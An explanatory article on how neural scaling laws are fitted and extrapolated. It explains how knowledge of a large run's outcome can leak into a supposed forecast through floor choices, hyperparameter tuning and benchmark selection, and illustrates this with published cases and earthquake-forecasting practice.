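# Forecasting Neural Scaling Laws in Advance: How Tuning and Benchmark Reuse Leak Future Information

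## Scaling laws and what it means to forecast with them

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss or score as a function of the computation, parameters or training data used. Researchers train several small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how a much larger model should perform. The small models must belong to the same "model family" as the large one, meaning that they share an architecture and a training distribution and differ only in parameter count and amount of training data (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*). Companies that build language models use these curves to decide how large the next model should be before they pay to train it. Such a curve is a forecast only if the people who fitted it did not already know, directly or indirectly, how the larger model performed.

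### Training runs, loss and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets these parameters. Software feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An update rule called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

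Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, usually on text kept out of training. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.6 means the correct token typically got a probability of about 2.7%, and a loss of 1.956 means about 14%.

Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the training run. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, for N parameters and D training tokens. According to the appendix of *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing scaling-law methods, the model uses about 2 operations per parameter per token to make its prediction, and about 4 more in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. For Marin Community's openly released model *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which has 6.70 billion parameters and was trained on 6.96 billion tokens, the estimate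 is 2.8×10^20 FLOPs, close to the stated budget of 3×10^20.

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, not ones learned in training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied seven: the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how much text goes into one update), the length of the warm-up at the start, the weight decay, two constants inside the optimizer, and one that governs how the model encodes word positions. A recipe is the set of rules that determines the architecture, data, optimizer and hyperparameters at every size.

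A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, such as GSM8K for school mathematics or HumanEval for programming. Most people care more about benchmark scores than loss, but the scores are harder to extrapolate. The Delphi models' scores stay near chance below roughly 10^21 FLOPs, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

### The power law with a floor

The simplest useful scaling law has compute as its only input:

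L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after a run that used compute C. L∞ is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The floor is above zero because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable for any model. The excess loss, L(C) − L∞, is the part that more compute can still remove. The amplitude A sets the excess loss at a reference amount of compute, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

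Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), whatever the starting point, so on a plot with logarithmic axes the excess loss is a straight line with slope −α. Real curves follow that line only over a middle range. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) place this range between an early plateau, where the model does little better than a best guess, and the floor. They warn that a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the slope and the floor.

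As an example, an invented laboratory has a model family with a floor of 1.6, an amplitude A of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.15, with compute measured in units of 10^18 FLOPs. The laboratory trains four models with one recipe, each with ten times the compute of the last. Such a series is called a scaling ladder. The laboratory wants to forecast a target run that uses a hundred times the compute of the top rung.

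| Run | Compute (FLOPs) | Excess loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 10^18 | 2.000 | 3.600 |
| Ladder | 10^19 | 1.416 | 3.016 |
| Ladder | 10^20 | 1.002 | 2.602 |
| Ladder | 10^21 | 0.710 | 2.310 |
| Target | 10^23 | 0.356 | 1.956 |

Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or about 100 times for α = 0.15, as the last two rows show. The invented values are in the range that researchers find for real models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted the best loss at each compute budget with an exponent fixed at 1/6 and got a floor of 1.52.

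### Parameters and data

Compute alone does not describe a run, because a laboratory can spend the same budget on a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. The two-variable law separates these:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α′ + b/D^β

E is again the floor. The term a/N^α′ is the loss from having too few parameters, and b/D^β is the loss from having too few training tokens. The constants a and b set the size of these terms, and α′ and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Most papers write the parameter exponent as plain α, but the prime here distinguishes it from the compute exponent. Researchers estimate all five constants at once by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between the formula and the measured losses.

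The compute law follows from this one. Hold compute fixed, so that 6ND is constant, and every 1% added to N takes about 1% off D. The parameter term then falls by α′ percent of itself and the data term rises by β percent of itself. The best split is the point where the two changes cancel, α′·a/N^α′ = β·b/D^β. As the budget grows, that condition keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio, so they shrink together, and the appendix of Lourie and colleagues derives the result: N grows as C^(β/(α′+β)), D as C^(α′/(α′+β)), and the excess loss falls as a power of compute with exponent

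α = α′β/(α′ + β).

If both exponents are 0.3, α is 0.15, the value in the invented example. In real fits, the two exponents can differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports α′ = 0.30, β = 0.43 and a floor of 1.84 on a large web-text corpus called FineWeb, and 0.36, 0.46 and 1.69 on a more heavily filtered version of it. These give compute exponents of about 0.18 and 0.20. The floor depends on the data as much as on the model, so a floor fitted on one corpus can't be reused for another.

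The derivation also assumes that runs split their compute well between parameters and data and use well-chosen hyperparameters. If a ladder's small runs are badly tuned, the ladder follows a different curve from the one-variable law.

Two early laws are the historical reference points. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that language model loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues popularized the two-variable form in 2022, but the two groups disagreed about how fast parameters should grow relative to data.

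### Why laboratories forecast from small runs

A laboratory cannot try out its choices on the target run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOPs to dollars by dividing by the FLOPs a chip actually delivers per hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. Under their middle assumptions (an Nvidia H800 chip at 25% of its peak speed, rented for $2.25 an hour), the hypothetical target run costs about $250,000, and the extremes of their ranges give $120,000 and $560,000. The four ladder runs together use a ninetieth of the target's compute, which costs about $2,800.

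The invented target run of 10^23 FLOPs is small by current standards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026, at about 5×10^26 FLOPs, or 5,000 times as many. A company trains a model of that size once and has to accept the result. Epoch AI also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

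Small training runs use far less compute than large ones. If parameters and data grow at the same rate, compute rises with the square of model size, so Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Experimentation is still expensive in total. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, about $500 million of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments at various scales account for part of the rest, alongside synthetic data and models that were never released.

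A forecaster can skip the fitted curve and assume that the target will do no better than the best small model. Choshen and colleagues tried baselines of this kind on more than 40 model families and found an average error of 18%. In the invented example, the same assumption gives 2.310 for a run that reaches 1.956, which is also an error of 18%.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Predicting a run larger than any measured is extrapolation, which is much less reliable than interpolating between two measured runs because no measurement at a larger scale constrains the curve.

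In practice the laboratory does not know that its floor is 1.6 and has to estimate it from the same four losses, which are noisy. Choshen and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by up to about 4% between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Suppose three analysts each assume a different floor and fit A and α to the ladder by least squares.

| Assumed floor | Fitted α | Largest miss on the ladder | Loss at 3.2×10^19 | Loss at 10^22 | Loss at 10^23 | Loss at 10^25 |
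|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.129 | 0.013 | 2.803 | 2.066 | 1.894 | 1.672 |
| 1.6 | 0.150 | 0.000 | 2.791 | 2.102 | 1.956 | 1.778 |
| 1.8 | 0.178 | 0.019 | 2.777 | 2.150 | 2.033 | 1.902 |

Every curve comes within 1% of the loss at every rung, so with real noise nobody could tell them apart. Between the rungs, at 3.2×10^19 FLOPs, the curves differ by 0.026. At the target they differ by 0.139, more than five times as much, and the gap keeps widening until it reaches 0.4, the difference between the highest and lowest floors.

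Estimating the exponent adds further error. If the floor were known, the fit would be an ordinary linear regression on logarithms, and Lourie and colleagues give a formula for the weight of each rung in the forecast. For the invented ladder, the weights are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3, from the smallest run to the largest. A 2% error in the excess loss at the top rung therefore becomes a 2.6% error at the target. The smallest run is often the worst tuned, and an error there moves the forecast 0.8 times as much in the opposite direction.

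If every rung carries independent noise of the same relative size σ, the uncertainty of the fitted excess loss is σ·√(1/4 + d²/5), where d is the distance from the middle of the ladder in log10 compute. The uncertainty is 0.5σ in the middle, 0.84σ at the top rung and 1.64σ at the target. On this scale, the step from 10^21 to 10^23 is as long as the step from 10^19 to 10^21.

This uncertainty is relative to the excess loss, which is shrinking. The excess loss halves between the top rung and the target, so with σ at 2%, the error in the loss is about 0.012 at both. In this example, most of the error comes from the floor. Lourie and colleagues saw the same in real models. They fitted several independent samples of 128 runs, at sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, and the curves agreed near the data but then diverged, with floor estimates that varied widely. They conclude that such estimates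 are unreliable until the curve has started to flatten out. Zhao and Ren draw an uncertainty band that widens with log distance, but it is too narrow because it takes the floor and the power law itself as given. Other families of curves can also fit the same ladder.

Forecasts for real models get more accurate as the largest model in the fit gets closer in size to the target. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, using a parameter term from earlier work. Their error was 37% when the largest model in the fit had 8.7 billion parameters, 25% at 13 billion and 15% at 30 billion.

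Long extrapolations can still succeed. Marin Community registered a forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOPs, the same size as the invented target. The forecast was based on models that together used 1/300 of that compute, and it came within 0.2% of the final loss.

### Why a good fit is not foresight

A curve can fit past runs very well and still be no evidence that anyone could have predicted the result, because someone who already knew the result may have chosen parts of the curve. Suppose the invented target run has finished at 1.956, and a researcher then fits a curve to the four ladder runs. All three floors in the table fit the ladder acceptably, but only 1.6 also matches the target. The researcher keeps 1.6, perhaps honestly believing it gives the better-behaved fit, and publishes a plot in which a curve through four small runs passes through the large one. A reader who sees only the plot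 cannot tell it from a forecast made a year earlier. A leak occurs when knowledge of the outcome influences a choice that should have come before it. Besides the floor, leaks can affect the hyperparameters of the small runs, the selection of runs to fit, the benchmark and its metric, and the type of curve. Whether the choices came before the outcome matters more than how closely the curve fits. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted its law only to runs below 10^19 FLOPs and then trained five more models, whose losses came within 0.66% of the predictions. If the five models had been trained before the law was fitted, the same 0.66% would have been much weaker evidence.

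## Telling a forecast from a reconstruction

In the running example, the laboratory could publish the same curve through the same four small runs, with a predicted loss of 1.956, in four situations that differ in what the forecasters knew when they made each choice.

| Kind of claim | What the forecasters knew | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective forecast | They fixed every choice before the outcome existed. | The laboratory publishes 1.956, then starts the target run. |
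| Blind forecast | The outcome existed, but they can show that they had no access to it. | The target run has finished. An outside analyst receives only the four ladder losses and predicts 1.956. |
| Replayed forecast | The outcome was already known, but they ran a frozen procedure on data cut off at an earlier date. | After the target run, the laboratory runs an unchanged fitting script on the ladder alone. |
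| Reconstruction | They knew the outcome while some choices were still open. | The researcher sees 1.956, then settles on a floor of 1.6. |

Each of these claims has an information cutoff, which is the date and the largest scale beyond which no information may influence the forecast. In a blind forecast, the cutoff applies to the analyst, who has never seen the target loss. In a replayed forecast, it applies only to the software's input data, and the person who wrote the software may have already known the target loss. A clean forecast is a prospective or blind one in which nobody has found a leak, though there may still be one.

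### One question for every choice

The test is a single question: would this choice have been the same had the outcome been different?

The researcher who tried floors of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 kept 1.6 because it gave a predicted loss of 1.956. Had the target run finished at 2.03, the researcher would have used the same four small runs but kept 1.8, which gives 2.033. The floor fails the test because its choice depended on the target run's result, so the published curve is a reconstruction, even if nothing is wrong with the four runs.

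The same test applies to every other choice. Suppose the smallest run's loss came out too high, which pulls the forecast for the target down. The laboratory can drop that run if it had already decided to ignore anything below 10^19 FLOPs, but not if it decides this only after seeing that the forecast was too low. The choice of hyperparameters fails the test if the laboratory retunes the small runs until they line up with the large one. The choice of benchmark or metric fails if the laboratory tried several and reported the one that the curve predicted well. The choice of stopping point fails if the laboratory reads the target's loss at whichever moment of training best matches the forecast, or keeps adding runs to the fit until the curve agrees with the target.

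A dated record can show that a researcher made a choice before the outcome existed, so the outcome can't have influenced it. Without such a record, that influence is hard to rule out, because nobody can rerun history and the researcher's own memory of why the choice seemed natural isn't much evidence.

One study can pass on some choices and fail on others. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied verifiers, which are models that grade the outputs of other models. In one experiment they retrained a verifier on outputs from a newer model and measured the damage. They hashed six predictions beforehand, storing a digital fingerprint that would no longer match the text if anyone edited it. But an exploratory pilot had already informed the first three, and only the last three were untested. Five of the six held, and the one that failed was one the pilot had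 informed.

### Why holding out existing runs is not enough

Papers on scaling laws often fit a curve to the smaller runs in a collection and check it on the larger ones. This held-out split prevents the fitting software from adjusting the curve to the larger runs, but the authors could usually see all the runs while they were designing the method.

Suppose the laboratory in the running example treats its finished target run as held out and tries the three floors. The forecasts miss by −3.2%, 0% and +3.9%. A forecaster who had to pick one floor without seeing the target would miss by 2.4% on average, but authors who see all three results and publish the best one report an error of zero. Each fit used only the four small runs, so the authors could describe the split accurately and still report an error that is far too low. They also choose where to cut the collection and whether to write it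 up at all.

A data split can serve as a blind test if nobody looks at the held-out part until the method is final. *AuditLock* (2026), a study of synthetic copies of tabular data, describes such a procedure. The researchers randomly divided households into development, selection and audit sets. Before reading the audit set, they recorded their rules and hashes of the data in an append-only ledger, and they ran each audit once. They note that "pre-specified" here means recorded in their own ledger, not registered with a third party.

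The results of famous training runs are hard to hold out, because anyone who works on scaling laws has probably read them, and knowing them influences which formulas seem sensible. OPT, for example, had already been trained when Choshen and colleagues predicted its loss, so their test was retrospective, however carefully they ran it.

### How earthquake forecasters handle it

Seismologists have the same problem, since it is much easier to fit a model to past earthquakes than to predict new ones. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), a review, describes four kinds of test. A prospective test compares a forecast with earthquakes that happen after its release. A delayed prospective test, the counterpart of a blind forecast, uses models that have stayed isolated from all data recorded after the forecast date. A retrospective test uses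 past earthquakes that the modelers may already know about. A pseudo-prospective test falls between these. The modelers build a forecast from data up to some past date and score it on what followed, as in a replayed forecast. According to the review, knowledge of the later earthquakes can still influence the modelers, even if only indirectly.

The prospective tests came out of Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), a working group in California that began in 2001. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes the design. Scientists fitted their models to a standard data set of past earthquakes, then submitted the number of events they expected in each of many bins, defined by place, time and magnitude. The first experiment covered California from 2006 to 2011, and the models could use only data from before 2006. The bins correspond to the benchmark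 and metric in a scaling forecast, and the organizers defined them before any of the earthquakes being forecast happened. According to the same paper, the prospective design "effectively eliminates concerns about overfitting".

RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which coordinates such tests worldwide. Its Italian experiment began on 1 August 2009. A testing center at ETH Zurich held the eighteen five-year forecasts, so the modelers did not have the only copies.

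A pseudo-prospective test avoids the five-year wait for a result by scoring the forecast on past data. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations* (2019) reports fourteen such tests, each scoring a forecast built from a training period on the five years immediately after it. The first test period was 1999–2003, and each later one started a year after the one before, ending with 2012–2016. Neighboring test periods share four of their five years, and the whole span has room for only three that don't overlap. Replaying a scaling law at many cutoffs on one scaling ladder has the same weakness, because the replays share most of their runs.

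Seismologists cannot influence an earthquake, but the people who forecast a training run often train the model too. They choose its hyperparameters and can stop or restart the run. A prospective scaling forecast therefore needs rules for conducting the target run as well as for fitting the curve. Scaling researchers wait only weeks or months for a result, so they have less reason than seismologists to settle for a replay.

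### Three published cases

One way to get more accuracy out of a language model is to sample several answers and keep the one that a verifier scores highest. Researchers plot accuracy against the number of samples, and checking such a plot is expensive because it takes many more generated answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, designed an audit that generates answers until it can place every point of the plot within 1/32 of its true value, with 95% confidence. They also fitted a formula for how many answers the audit needs:

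N ≈ 2.16·K·M + 15.13·K/ε + 12.88·Σ/ε²

M is the number of questions, K is the largest number of samples per question, and ε is the precision, 1/32. Σ measures how much the correctness of the selected answer varies between repeated tries at the same question, summed along the curve. In the new study, M was 100, K was 64 and Σ was 2.57, so the three terms come to about 13,800, 31,000 and 33,800 answers. The published prediction was 78,656 answers, and the audit used 79,133, a difference of 0.6%.

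By their account, Sarkar and Baichoo fitted the three coefficients to audits of 217 stored collections of answers before they generated any answers for the new study, including its pilots. The coefficients therefore didn't depend on the new audit's result, so that part is prospective. But they measured Σ on 409,448 separate answers to the same questions, five times as many as the audit used, so nobody could have calculated the figure of 78,656 before the study began. The study tested a rule, set in advance, for calculating from Σ how many answers an audit needs.

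To predict the number of answers in advance, a forecaster would have had to guess Σ. In the stored collections that Sarkar and Baichoo kept for evaluation, Σ was about 24% of its largest possible value. Using 24% in the formula gives about 95,500 answers, which is 21% too many. Even with Σ known, the 0.6% error was partly luck. When Sarkar and Baichoo resampled the questions behind Σ, the prediction ranged from 69,096 to 89,152 answers, and the observed figure is itself an average of three audits that used between 78,200 and 80,400.

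Cieślak and Łubiński are stricter about the label for a forecast of their own. It concerns language models that write engine designs. A design succeeds if it is feasible and also has the right mass, and the verifier scores feasibility only. They judge the verifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. As a model learns to write feasible designs, most of its remaining failures are feasible designs with the wrong mass. A feasibility score can't tell those from successes, so the AUC falls towards 0.5 even if the verifier is as good as ever. For a new model they forecast

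AUC = (1 − q)·A + q/2

where q is the share of the new model's failures that are feasible, and A is the verifier's AUC against infeasible designs alone, measured on an older model. For one group of three new models, q was 0.429. With A at about 0.95 the forecast is 0.757, and the measured value was 0.748.

They fixed the formula and A, then trained twelve more models. Before computing any AUC on those models, they registered an expected error of 0.030, and the actual error was 0.020. But when they registered it, they had already read how often the new models' designs succeeded, which gave them a rough idea of q, so they call the test pre-specified and "not a fully prospective forecast".

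The leak could not have changed the formula, which would have been the same whatever the success rates were. It might have changed the expected error, because the forecast is easy when q is close to 1, where both the formula and a guess of pure chance give about 0.5. The six models with lower q are therefore the real test. On those, the error was 0.016, compared with 0.036 for a simpler rule that assumes a perfect verifier. The forecast is closest to a blind forecast with one leak, which the forecasters disclosed. The models' outputs already existed, but nobody had computed the quantity being forecast.

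They also registered a stricter forecast of how the AUC would change during training, before sampling any outputs from the intermediate stages. They expected an error of 0.03 and got 0.049, within their stated tolerance of 0.06. Assuming no change between stages gave an error of 0.096. This test used a different task and one training run of each kind, so the larger error is weak evidence of how much the earlier leak had helped.

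The case closest to the running example is a forecast of pretraining loss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, present a public platform for testing new language model architectures with scaling laws. They trained ladders from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs for two existing architectures, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, and fitted a law to each. They describe freezing the coefficients and then training four larger models, at 2.0×10^20 to 9.8×10^20 FLOPs. On this description, the coefficients are prospective. The predictions missed by +0.18%, +0.31%, −0.30% and −0.49%, an average absolute error of 0.32% (0.33% if the law leaves out learning rate and batch size).

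Wang and colleagues trained the target runs themselves and chose each one's learning rate and batch size, which the law takes as inputs. They used a single recipe per run, which removes the worry that they retuned until the loss matched. Once the losses were in, they compared two ways of fitting the law on the same four runs. The alternative did better, with an error of 0.07% against 0.39% on OLMo3, but they kept the original because it followed the best runs on the ladder more closely. Leaked information usually favors the option with the lower error, so this choice probably doesn't reflect a leak.

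The forecast reached ten times the compute of the ladder's largest run, while the hypothetical laboratory wants to forecast to a hundred times. The same frozen laws were less accurate outside the ladder's conditions. Wang and colleagues trained eleven one-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on about 150 billion tokens, far more data per parameter than any ladder run of that size had received. The law predicted too high a loss for all of them, by about 1% on average. Errors all in the same direction suggest that the law is biased under these conditions, and averaging over more runs of the same kind would not remove the bias.

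### What a retrospective test can settle

A prospective test of the running example requires a training run that costs about $250,000, and it produces one number. An analyst can run the laboratory's fitting procedure over all its old ladders in an afternoon. Retrospective tests also cover far more cases. Sarkar and Baichoo could test their formula in advance on only one new study, but they could check its general form against 1,085 settings of their audit on stored answers.

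Such tests are good at finding methods that don't work. Hindsight mostly helps a method, so one that fails with that help is unlikely to do well without it. When Sarkar and Baichoo replaced Σ by a cruder worst-case figure, the typical error of their formula rose from 4.7% to 18.1% across those settings. That was a good reason to drop the cruder version before collecting new answers. The Italian earthquake experiment did similar screening. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports how the submitted forecasts scored on older earthquakes, partly to confirm that each file contained what its modelers had intended and partly to identify models that failed consistently.

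Testing on past data can also lead us to reject a good model. The Italian study warns that past data may be of lower quality than the data in the prospective test, so a model can fail because of poor records. The past cases may also be unrepresentative. Cieślak and Łubiński first tried their formula on 57 pairings of stored models, where its error was 0.028, slightly worse than the simpler rule's 0.026. In most of those pairings q was close to 1, where almost any rule looks accurate. The formula's advantage appeared only in the twelve later models, so dropping it because of the first 57 results would probably have been a mistake.

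A good retrospective score is harder to interpret than a bad one. It shows that some version of the method can describe what happened, but it doesn't give the error to expect on the next target, because that depends on how many versions the researchers tried and how many more they would have tried if the first had missed. For the earthquake models, even deciding which old data counted as unseen was difficult, because the modelers had used different stretches of the record. The Italian study concluded that working this out for each model would take a separate investigation.

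## How hyperparameter tuning leaks the future

Even if a forecaster fixes the floor, the benchmark and the curve in advance, the target run's result can still influence the forecast through the small runs. Someone has to choose the hyperparameters for each small run, and those choices partly determine its loss. A laboratory that has seen its forecast miss can retrain all four small runs in the running example with different hyperparameters for only about $2,800.

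### The best loss is only the best one found

A scaling law usually describes the best loss that a model family can reach at each scale. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they try a number of configurations (complete sets of hyperparameters) and record the lowest loss. The recorded loss at each scale is therefore the best possible loss plus a tuning gap, which shrinks as they try more configurations.

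Hyperparameter tuning leaks future information when the settings for the smaller runs depend on how the target run turned out. In the most direct case, suppose the laboratory finishes the target run, notes which learning rate and warm-up worked, and retrains the ladder of smaller runs with settings derived from them. The new losses are real and reproducible, but each one now depends on the results of an experiment that used a hundred times the compute of the largest of them.

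Uneven tuning effort is harder to spot. Suppose the forecast loss is too low. Someone suspects that the smallest run was badly tuned, tries thirty more configurations and finds a better one, which raises the forecast to match the target. The suspicion was correct, and the new loss is a better measurement than the old one. But nobody would have retuned the run if the first forecast had matched, so the target result has influenced the ladder even though every number in it is accurate.

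### How an error at one rung moves the forecast

The effect of a tuning gap depends on which rung has it. If the floor is known, the logarithm of the excess loss, y, is a straight line in u, the logarithm of compute. Least squares gives the line a slope of Σ(u_j − ū)y_j / Σ(u_i − ū)², where ū is the average u of the rungs, and the line always passes through the average point (ū, ȳ). The forecast at the target's position u* is therefore ȳ plus the slope times (u* − ū). Collecting the terms that multiply each y_j turns the forecast into a weighted sum of the rungs:

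forecast of y at u* = Σ w_j·y_j, where w_j = 1/n + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/Σ(u_i − ū)²

Lourie and colleagues use this formula to weight the rungs. On the running ladder, ū is 19.5, the sum in the denominator is 5, and the target lies 3.5 from the center, which gives the same weights as before. The table also shows the forecast if poor tuning makes a rung's excess loss 5% too high.

| Rung with the error | u_j − ū | Weight | Forecast loss (correct value 1.956) |
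|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.942 |
| 10^19 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.954 |
| 10^20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.966 |
| 10^21 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.979 |
| All four | | 1.0 | 1.973 |

The smallest run has a negative weight because raising the left end of a line tilts its right end down. A poorly tuned small run makes the laboratory's progress up the ladder look faster than it was, and extrapolating that progress to the target makes the forecast too optimistic.

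Apart from luck, retuning can only lower a rung's loss, but it can raise or lower the forecast. If the losses at all four rungs start 5% too high, the forecast is 1.973. Carefully tuning only the two smallest runs raises it to 1.990, and carefully tuning only the two largest lowers it to 1.940. A researcher who knows the target loss could reach almost any forecast in between by choosing which runs to tune next, without reporting any false numbers.

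These signs depend on the floor being fixed in advance. If the laboratory estimates the floor from the same four losses, the error at the smallest run has the opposite effect. An inflated first loss followed by three correct ones looks like a curve that drops steeply and then flattens, so the fit puts the floor at about 1.82 instead of the true 1.6, and the forecast rises to 2.02. The forecast error is then 3.4%, compared with 0.7% when the floor is known. The fitted curve still passes within 0.011 of all four losses, so a plot of the fit would not reveal the problem.

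### Why small models need the most search

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a ladder needs. They fitted laws to a ladder of models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. They trained each model on 32 tokens per parameter, so a test run used 64 times the compute of a 34-million-parameter run. They drew configurations at random from wide ranges, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and batches from 64 to 4,096 sequences. They trained between 826 and 934 configurations at each ladder size, 128 at each validation size and 64 at the test size.

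They then refitted the law using only part of the search. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the losses were too scattered to fit reliably. At 64 the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only at 256. Other choices that researchers argue about mattered less. All six ways of counting a model's parameters gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error on the test models by 98%, but the law was recognizable without it.

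Small models need more search because fewer of their configurations perform well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. On the running example's scale, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3, if a token holds four or five characters. At these rates, four random tries have a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. If a forecaster gives every rung four tries, the smallest models end up tuned worst, even though the equal budget may seem fair.

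A short argument shows how fast the gap closes. Near the best configuration, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so configurations within a gap g of the best loss lie within a distance proportional to √g. If γ independent directions matter, the share of random configurations that close is proportional to g^(γ/2). The best of M tries typically sits where that share is about 1/M, which gives

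tuning gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Lourie and colleagues call γ the effective number of hyperparameters. They varied seven settings, but γ fell to 1 as the models grew. Doubling the number of tries halves the gap to the best loss when γ is 2 and quarters it when γ is 1. By their calculation, 100 tries at γ = 2 get as close to the best loss as about 14 tries at γ = 1 or 858 at γ = 3.

The formula holds only if repeating a run gives the same loss. Real losses vary with the random seed, so keeping the lowest loss from a long search can also give a value that is too low by luck. *Predict before you train* describes keeping the lowest loss over both learning rate and seed for each of 136 combinations of compute and model size. The lowest of four seeds is on average about one standard deviation below their mean, an advantage that a target run trained once doesn't have. This bias can't have done much harm in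 that study, since the average error on the five later models was 0.26%.

### The Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

The best-known dispute about scaling laws came partly from training small models with settings that suited large ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied how to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, most of them with the same routine: 250,000 updates, 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, and a warm-up of 3,000 updates. They concluded that, for compute C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In the following years, developers trained very large models on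 modest amounts of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They found that the optimal number of parameters and the optimal number of training tokens each scale with compute to a power of about 0.5, so ten times the compute should go with 3.2 times as many of each. They tested this rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tasks. This was a prospective test of how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, but not of a predicted loss.

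Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run to last about 130 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling gradually throughout. The loss early in such a run is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached after the same number of tokens, so using it makes training on less text look worse than it is.

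Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation and others with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result on two web-text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, and then made corrections one at a time.

| Setup | Parameter exponent, RefinedWeb | Parameter exponent, OpenWebText2 | Model growth for 10× compute (RefinedWeb) |
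|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 | 6.8× |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 5.1× |
| Also match the warm-up to the model's size | 0.602 | 0.603 | 4.0× |
| Also match the learning rate decay to the budget | 0.571 | 0.574 | 3.7× |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 3.1× |

The schedule made little difference. The last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token, mattered more because it takes up a large share of the compute in small models but not in large ones. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every size. The smallest models should have finished training before it ended, so they did well only if they trained for longer than would otherwise have been worthwhile. The batches were also too big for small models, which received only a few hundred updates.

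Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small scales and by very little at larger ones. In the running example, an extra 0.5 of loss on the smallest run would make its excess loss 25% too high. If the floor is known, this one badly configured run would lower the forecast from 1.956 to 1.898, a 3% error.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layers, which convert tokens into vectors and are a large part of a small model. Pearce and Song used the law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to simulate models in Kaplan's range of sizes, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78 when they left out the embeddings. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and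 got an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for their oversized batches. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted figure, which already corrected for part of the tuning problem. When Porian and colleagues used their tuned settings but kept the old parameter count and warm-up, they got an exponent of 0.717.

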